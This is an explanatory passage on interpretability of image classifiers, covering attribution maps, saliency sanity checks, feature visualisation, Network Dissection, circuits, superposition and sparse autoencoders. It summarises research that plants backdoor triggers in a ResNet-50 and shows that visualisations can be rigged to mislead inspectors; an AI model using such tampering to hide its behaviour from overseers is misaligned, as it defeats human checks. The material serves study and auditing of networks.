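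The advantage of labelled photographs can be larger on specialised images. CLIP did poorly on satellite pictures, traffic signs and tissue scans, and on most datasets a classifier trained on CLIP's features was 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than CLIP using only the class names. The builder of the golf-cart detector for a car park could start with SigLIP 2 and two phrases, then train a final layer once the camera has taken enough pictures to label. If the owner later wants to detect delivery vans too, the builder can use phrases for them until there are enough pictures of vans to train on.

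## Why image classifiers are studied so often, and how single predictions are explained

A classifier's accuracy and confidence don't show which parts of a photograph led to its answer. Interpretability researchers look for this kind of information by examining the numbers inside a trained network or by changing the input and recording how the output changes. Much of this research has used image classifiers. Its methods for explaining single predictions usually produce attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that, according to the method, support a given class.

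### Why researchers chose classifiers

Researchers studied image classifiers partly to find out why they worked. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without this understanding, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". After inspecting AlexNet's filters, they narrowed those in the first layer from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four, which improved accuracy.

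Classifiers are also convenient to study, partly because every output has a known name. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, relied on this when they generated pictures of whole classes. They started from a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to maximize

$$z_k(x) - \lambda\,\|x\|^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the logit (raw score) of class $k$ and the second term penalizes large pixel values. Because the network had trained on labels, they knew which unit to maximize. Earlier researchers who tried this with a network trained without labels needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right unit. But the name only records the label used in training. The "hummingbird" logit also rises for a bird feeder.

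Each output is a single number, so a program can compute how it changes with each pixel. Researchers still have to choose between a class's logit and its softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues got poor pictures when they maximized the probability instead of the logit, probably because the probability of "dog" also rises when the logits of other classes fall.

A classifier computes its whole answer in one pass through its layers, and one backward pass gives the derivatives of a class score with respect to every pixel. An MLLM needs a new pass for each piece of text it writes, so a researcher first has to decide which piece to explain.

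People can look at the inputs, altered or generated inputs, and the maps. This makes errors easy to notice, but it also lets researchers choose a method because its maps look convincing.

Many classifiers have public weights and are small enough to run on one graphics card. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, while Qwen3-VL has roughly ten thousand times as many. Papers often study the same few networks, mainly AlexNet, VGG, Inception and ResNet-50, which makes their results easier to compare. But many findings come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and may not apply to other designs.

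Finally, researchers can compare maps with the boxes people have drawn around objects. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes and entered the localization part of the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their network had trained only on class labels, and its top-5 error was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) measured a top-1 localization error of 61.1 per cent for gradient maps and 56.5 per cent for their own method on the same network. But these scores measure how well a map finds the object, which may not be what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises golf carts by the grass around them, an accurate map will mark the grass and score badly.

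### Gradient maps

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a dog and a cat, which ImageNet's list calls "boxer" and "tiger cat". Suppose a classifier returns "dog" for such a photograph. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues shows where a tiny change to the image would change the dog logit most. A program runs the photograph through the network, then works backwards through the layers to find the derivative of the dog logit with respect to each of the 150,528 pixel values. Every pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and the map keeps the largest one, ignoring its sign:

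$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|,$$

where $c$ stands for red, green or blue. If the derivatives at one pixel are 0.02, -0.05 and 0.01, the map's value there is 0.05. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

These derivatives act as weights for the pixels, but only for very small changes to this one photograph. They don't measure how much each pixel contributed to the answer. If the network's response to a muzzle has levelled off, making the muzzle slightly clearer barely changes the output, so the gradient there is near zero even if the answer depends on the muzzle.

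Maps for two similar classes can also look alike. In the earlier three-feature example, fur raises both the dog and the cat logits, so pixels that show fur would get high values in both maps. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the dog and cat maps were nearly identical with Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a network responds to the object or to its surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square at positions across the whole image. They then mapped the probability for each position, so low values mark the parts of the image that matter to the prediction. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, covering the dog's face should lower the probability of "dog".

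One of their test images showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible, it predicted "tennis ball". Similarly, in the three-feature example, hiding only the muzzle changes the logits from 3, 1 and -1 to 1, 2 and 0. The probability of "dog" falls from 0.87 to 0.24, and the prediction changes to "cat".

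Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects, but they presented only three images, and later tests with replaced backgrounds showed that networks also rely on the surroundings. Occlusion can also miss objects that matter. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the answer, covering one changes little, so both may look unimportant on the map. Grey squares rarely appear in training photographs, so the square itself may cause part of any drop. The method is also slow because each position of the square needs another pass through the network.

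### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its filters respond to complex things, such as parts of objects, and still keep track of where they are. In VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, each filter $m$ in this layer produces a 14-by-14 grid of numbers $A^m$. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every number in the grid and averages these derivatives to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the grids using these weights and replaces negative results with zero:

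$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = \max\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m A^m_{ij},\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, here 196. The program enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

Suppose the layer has only two filters, one for muzzles and one for pointed ears, with weights of 0.5 and -0.2 for "dog" and -0.3 and 0.4 for "cat".

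| Position | Muzzle filter | Ear filter | Dog map | Cat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog's head | 4 | 1 | 2.0 - 0.2 = 1.8 | -1.2 + 0.4 = -0.8, shown as 0 |
| cat's head | 1 | 5 | 0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5, shown as 0 | -0.3 + 2.0 = 1.7 |

The dog and cat maps each mark only the named animal. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps sometimes marked other objects as well when they left out the step that removes negative values. The maps are coarse, so the researchers also multiplied them by Guided Backpropagation maps. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows details such as the cat's stripes.

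Selvaraju and colleagues then altered the photograph slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as a strength of their method. It also means that a clear map of the dog is not evidence that the network classified the photograph as a dog, and neither animal's map explains why the network classified it as an airliner.

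To test whether the maps match the network's behaviour, the Grad-CAM paper compared Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps, which is 1 when two maps put all positions in the same order, was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation, so Grad-CAM agreed more closely, but still weakly.

### LIME and the husky study

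Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without access to its weights or gradients. For an image, the method has five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of the patches greyed out.
3. Run the copies through the classifier and record the probability of the class, such as "dog".
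4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, using only a small number of patches.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the altered copy $z$, $z'$ records which patches are visible, and $g$ is the weighted sum. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original photograph $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance.

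Suppose the photograph has three patches, the dog, the cat and a lawn. The probability of "dog" is 0.8 for the whole picture, 0.2 without the dog, 0.9 without the cat and 0.75 without the lawn. A weighted sum fits all four results exactly, with a constant of 0.25 and weights of 0.6 for the dog, -0.1 for the cat and 0.05 for the lawn, so LIME would highlight the dog. With many patches and a real network, the fit is only approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it may be poor if the network is far from a weighted sum even near this photograph, though a user can measure how well it fits the copies. They also note that LIME can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone isn't confined to patches. Explaining one prediction of an Inception network took about ten minutes.

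LIME became well known for the example of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier faulty on purpose, though people often retell the story as an accident. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was, then trained a simple weighted sum on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

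The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. The other two misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

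| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of it may come from seeing them a second time. Nearly half of the students had suspected the snow from the start. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

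### Maps of randomised networks

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on a public Inception v3 network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the final layer to the first, and recomputed the maps after each step.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the total by the change in each pixel. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several steps. Only the signs of the values changed quickly,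 which a person looking at the map could easily miss.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, then trained networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, but on new images they did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit, which made it look as if the shape had led to the answer.

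They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The two looked very similar. One reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. The black background of a digit has a value of zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the network computes. Convolution has a similar effect. In a network with one layer of 3-by-3 filters, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are switched on. This pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, even if the filters are random.

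The test can wrongly count against a method. The lower layers keep their trained filters until the last steps and still respond to the bird's outline, so even a faithful map might still show the bird. Adebayo and colleagues also accept that a map which ignores the weights may contain information about the network's design, but such a map can't help someone find out what a particular network has learned.

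Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because a program that used the weights to generate random dots would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a vision transformer called HiT, finds that its maps change a great deal, and concludes that they show what the model uses. The result only supports the claim that HiT's maps depend on its weights.

Even a map that depends on the weights can be easy to misread. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) studies methods, such as integrated gradients, that meet two conditions. The scores add up to the change in the output between a reference image and the photograph, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sum of the scores for each. The paper proves that a positive score from such a method does not, in general, mean that increasing the feature raises the output. For example, suppose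 a model has one input and the output $4x - 3x^2$. The output rises from 0 at the reference $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so the score at $x = 1$ is 1. But the slope there is -2, so a slightly larger input lowers the output.

### Planted cues

To find out whether a map credits the right part of an image, researchers need to know what the network used. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of similar bird species, assigned each photograph one of two labels at random, and altered all the images given one of the two labels. They added a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or changed the brightness or hue, always in a known region. Because the labels were random, a network could beat random guessing on new images only by detecting the alteration.

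They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate. For these, they measured the share of a map's total credit that fell within the altered region $F$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A correct map should have a share close to 1. None of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently, including gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests, and LIME. The best was SHAP, which divides the credit using a formula for sharing winnings among players in a game. Its average share was 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, where a random map would score 40 per cent.

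The maps often marked a watermark when it was there but were worse at showing that an answer depended on its absence. A network can answer "no" because the corner has no watermark, but the map may instead mark parts of the bird. The networks must have relied more on the alteration as they became more accurate in training, but only SHAP's maps for watermarks showed this clearly.

Zhou and colleagues designed the test to avoid a problem in earlier ones. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and others gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images and found that it could also be very accurate from the animals alone, so the original network had not necessarily used the background. They have a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and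 Kim, 2019), which reports that some methods are more likely than others to wrongly credit unimportant features.

### Twelve planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50, four of each of three kinds. They trained it further on ImageNet with a few altered images, usually one in 3,000 for each fault, so that certain triggers led to wrong answers. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

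| Kind of trigger | Example | Wrong answer | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| patch pasted into the image | smiley face | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| texture transferred to the image | jaguar | vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| object already in the photograph | fork | cicada | 30.8% |

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images with pasted patches, measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position, and repeated the test with a VGG-19 network. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Gradient maps, LIME and three others beat the edge detector on average, but not by much. Plain Grad-CAM was not among the 16. The test suits occlusion because the cue is a single compact patch that a square can cover. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small cues, very large ones and combinations of cues.

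All of these methods need an image that contains the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown fault may not have. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods, two of them new, that generate or assemble pictures likely to produce the wrong answer. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100 and asked each person to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

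With the best single method, people identified the right trigger 47 per cent of the time on average. People who saw pictures from all nine methods were right 49 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. Results varied widely between faults. With the best method, 98 per cent of people identified the fork, but no method helped more than 26 per cent identify a wood-grain texture. Casper and colleagues point out that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find. They also caution that twelve faults and a multiple-choice survey are not enough evidence to dismiss a method that did badly.

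### Whether explanations help people

In one of two experiments with paid online workers, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 workers maps made for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so even the better maps helped only a little.

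In the other experiment, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from -2 to 2, with positive scores favoring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network. But Adebayo and colleagues later found that both kinds of map hardly change when a network's weights are random. The workers may have been responding more to differences between the two designs, or to how neat the maps looked, than to what the networks had learned.

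Maps have also helped researchers correct a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles, and the network often classified female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the classes the same size. Accuracy on a more balanced test set then rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The maps led to the correction, but counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the same problem.

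Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether non-experts could correct a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts but only 57 per cent of pages from websites on the two subjects, partly because it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". Online workers looked at LIME's explanations and chose words for the classifier to ignore. After three rounds of about four minutes each, its accuracy on the websites had clearly improved. Correcting an image classifier this way is harder, because no single input represents snow the way one input represents a word.

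Casper and colleagues report that attribution methods have generally had difficulty outperforming trivial alternatives in earlier evaluations, including studies of whether attribution maps help people predict a model's answers. They cite a 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in which looking at example images worked better than attribution maps on one task.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before relying on it. For the golf-cart detector, the builder could train a second network on pictures with a planted mark that the network has to use, then check whether the maps highlight the mark. If the real detector's maps later highlight the grass, the builder can replace the grass in some photographs and measure how the probability of "golf cart" changes. Even if the maps highlight only the cart, the detector may still be using the grass.

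## What has been found inside image classifiers

Attribution maps mark places in a photograph, but they don't describe what the network computes there. To study that, researchers look for images that produce large values in single hidden units or combinations of units. In a convolutional network, they usually treat all the positions of one filter as a single unit. Much of the most detailed work is on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest.

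### Generating an image for one unit

Feature visualisation generates an image that makes a chosen unit's number, its activation, as large as possible. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes by maximizing a logit. For a hidden unit $j$ with activation $a_j(x)$, the program searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_j(x) - R(x)\big),$$

where $R$ is a regulariser, a penalty on images that don't look like photographs. The program starts from random noise, computes how the activation changes with each pixel value, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

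Without the penalty, the result is mostly noise with fine repeating patterns, but the unit still responds strongly to it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, relates these patterns to adversarial examples and traces them partly to pooling and to filters that skip positions, both of which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The usual remedies each have a drawback. Blurring the image at every step suppresses the noise but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. Restricting the search to images that a separate generative model can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but some of what they show may come from that model.

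A single generated image can also suggest the wrong interpretation. For one unit in the middle of InceptionV1, the image contained eyes and downward curves, suggesting that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and their main common feature was fur. Real photographs supported the fur interpretation, and the unit even responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

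*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) visualises units that respond to several kinds of image. The "bell pepper" unit in the final layer, for example, responds to both red and green peppers, and an ordinary visualisation tends to mix them. The method divides the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, using the network's features. It then averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and starts the search from this blurred average instead of from noise. For "grocery store", the results resembled rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network ranked "grocery store" second for two of the generated images, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other. Because the search starts from real photographs, some of the detail in the results may come from them and not from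 the unit.

### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that somebody with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. In one example, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They combined an existing feather unit $F$, an existing doughnut unit $D$ and a small added classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images. In simplified form, the new unit computes

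$$A = \max\big(F - k(1-E),\,0\big) + \max\big(D - kE,\,0\big),$$

where $k$ is a large constant. Suppose that $F$ is 3, $D$ is 5 and $k$ is 100. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and $A$ is 3. During visualisation $E$ is 0, so the feather term is zero, $A$ is 5, and the search produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to exchange the visualisations of InceptionV1's whole final layer, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

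Another version needs no added classifier, because generated images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added terms to a ResNet-50 that are zero for photographs and become active only when activations exceed the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change.

These tricks require deliberate tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They compared activations layer by layer and found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths from photographs. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion may be too strong,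 since an image made to maximise one unit would probably activate the others in unusual amounts even if it correctly showed what that unit responds to. But the result is a good reason not to rely on visualisations alone.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network Dissection replaces a person's interpretation of pictures with a score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. Most of these labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each unit, a program finds the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions and marks those positions. It then compares the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that shows a concept, using the overlap score

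$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|},$$

or intersection over union. Suppose there are 10,000 positions in total. The unit marks 50 of them, dogs cover 200, and 30 of the marked positions are on dogs. The two areas together cover 50 + 200 - 30 = 220 positions, so the score is 30/220, or 0.14.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest score. This threshold is strict for common concepts and lenient for rare ones. If dogs covered 2,000 of the 10,000 positions, a unit with all 50 of its marked positions on dogs would score only 0.025. If wheels covered 50 positions, a unit with only four of its 50 marked positions on wheels would score 4/96, or 0.042, and count as a wheel detector. That overlap is still 16 times what chance would produce. According to Bau and colleagues, changing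 the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

Online workers judged the names a program had given to units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, along with descriptions of the same units written by people. The test included only units that people had already been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the program's names and 91 per cent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, partly because the labelled collection the program takes its names from has few concepts for simple patterns.

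Single units in the AlexNet layer match more recognisable concepts than combinations of those units do, although Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations seemed just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer, which means replacing each of its 256 numbers with a weighted sum of all of them in a way that loses no information. A network that reverses the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same answers as before, but the rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Training had therefore aligned single units with recognisable concepts more closely than accuracy requires.

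### Removing units

A unit can match a concept without affecting the network's answers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues therefore set units to zero and measured accuracy again. They used a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the network had never received labels for these things.

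| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| all but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time in the middle column and 0.27 per cent in the last. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on others, so the effect is not just due to picking units that happened to matter in the test. The other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already found that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but significantly lowers it for some classes.

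This is better evidence than a match alone, but it doesn't prove that a unit's name covers everything it responds to. If the "snow" unit also responds to white walls, setting it to zero removes both responses. Another unit in this network matched aeroplanes with an overlap score of only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6 per cent accuracy, giving both groups equal weight.

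### Curves, cars and dog heads in InceptionV1

Once researchers know what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, they can try to interpret the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of units and the weights that connect them a circuit. Their best-studied example is the curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each one responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this.

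| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| generate an image for the unit | the image shows curves |
| sort photographs by activation | strong activations come from clear curves at the right angle, moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| draw artificial curves | the unit responds near its own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| rotate photographs | as one unit's response fades, the next one's begins |
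| read the weights from earlier layers | positive weights from simpler curve detectors lie along a curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights |
| read the weights to later layers | units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors |
| set the weights by hand | the handmade units respond much like the originals |

The results of Geirhos and colleagues do little to weaken this case, because only the first test depends on a generated image. For the last test, *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the handmade and learned units across a range of radii and orientations and finds that they respond similarly.

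*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of these units more closely. Simple drawings of curves raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might mistake it for a clock detector. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Nearly all the strongest activations came from curves.

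However, the unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the pictures that activated it weakly. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and further analysis did reveal subtle curves in many of the pictures. Still, only one person did the labelling, and "curve detector" describes the strong responses much better than the weak ones. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also move the unit's activation by several standard deviations.

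Olah and colleagues describe a car detector deeper in the network. Its weights from the previous layer are positive for windows in the upper part of its field and for wheels in the lower part. Another circuit, for dogs' heads, has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, which suppress each other, and a later unit that responds to both. It would have been simpler for the network to combine eyes, fur and snouts without regard to their arrangement.

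### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic neurons, don't fit a single description. One in the layer mixed4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, so the unit is not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. The bell pepper unit's images also vary, but they all show the same kind of object.

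Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, make circuits hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be interpreted separately.

Olah and colleagues found a clue in the car circuit to why some units respond to unrelated things. The car detector responds only to cars, but in the next layer its output spreads over several units that respond mainly to dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has units. A layer with $n$ units has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but a very large number that are nearly at right angles.

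Suppose a layer has two units. A dog produces the activations (1, 0), a cat (0, 1) and a golf cart (0.7, 0.7), so both units are polysemantic. With inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, the next layer can recover all three:

$$\text{dog} = \max(u_1 - u_2, 0), \quad \text{cat} = \max(u_2 - u_1, 0), \quad \text{golf cart} = \max(u_1 + u_2 - 1, 0).$$

For the golf cart, these formulas give 0, 0 and 0.4. For a dog or a cat alone, only the matching output is above zero. But a dog and a cat at the same place give (1, 1), from which the next layer detects only a golf cart. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

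This remains a proposed explanation, which Olah and colleagues infer from the weights of one network. They didn't test whether a network with more units would separate its features. In an earlier experiment from *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet to 768 units. The wider layer matched more distinct concepts, as one would expect if the original had too few units. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant increase.

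### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a program can search for the directions instead of interpreting units one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that does this. It takes the activations $x$ at one position of a layer and describes them as a sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, which is never negative, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually more features than units. Training typically minimizes

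$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the description. The second, called the L1 penalty, favours descriptions with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the two-unit example, the golf cart's (0.7, 0.7) is 0.7 of the dog direction plus 0.7 of the cat direction, which gives a penalty of 1.4 in the second term (with $\lambda$ at 1). If the autoencoder has a third direction of length one that points between the two, a single feature with a strength of 0.99 gives the same result with a smaller penalty. Training would therefore tend to add a golf-cart feature. The penalty can also produce mistakes. For a dog and a cat together, it is 2 with two features but only 1.41 with one, so the autoencoder would also represent them with the golf-cart feature.

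In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the network's five earliest layers, using the ImageNet training images. To interpret a feature, she generated an image for it and looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the strongest. For curves, she also repeated the tests with artificial drawings.

The known curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations, and Gorton used an autoencoder to find new curve features that fill several of them. Some of the missing curves had apparently been stored in polysemantic neurons. Earlier researchers had described a "double curve" unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder divided it mainly into two features for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised $\lambda$, the double-curve feature became weaker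 and the other two became stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was at least partly a flaw in the decomposition. It also means that the features depend on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Another unit responds to object boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder divided it into a general boundary feature and a fur feature.

Gorton calls this a very early report. She believes her examples are typical but does not defend that claim systematically. She tested what the features respond to, but did not remove them to see whether the network's answers change, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues had done with units. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on vision transformers and CLIP, where the same question arises.

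Features can also extend beyond the part of a network under study. InceptionV1 divides its layers into branches with different filter sizes. Gorton at first trained sparse autoencoders on a single branch of mixed3b, expecting most features to stay within one branch. When she trained on the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on that branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across several layers. Tracing a circuit from one layer to the next could miss part of such a feature.

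Polysemantic neurons had been a major obstacle to the original circuits work. Researchers later found that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from language models, and Gorton then applied the method to InceptionV1. She argues from her results that the method's promise isn't limited to language. Her results are evidence that the method works on both kinds of network, but they don't test whether language models have anything like the curve or car circuits.

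### Concepts chosen in advance, and groups of classes

Sparse autoencoders produce features that somebody then has to interpret. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and others at Google introduced in 2018, starts from a concept that a person has chosen. Suppose the builder of the golf-cart detector suspects that it relies on grass. The builder collects pictures with grass and random pictures without it, runs both through the network, and trains a simple classifier to separate them by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weight vector $v$ is then the layer's direction for grass. The TCAV score is the share of golf-cart photographs for which a small step in this direction raises the golf-cart logit:

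$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{x : \nabla_h z_k(x)\cdot v > 0\big\},$$

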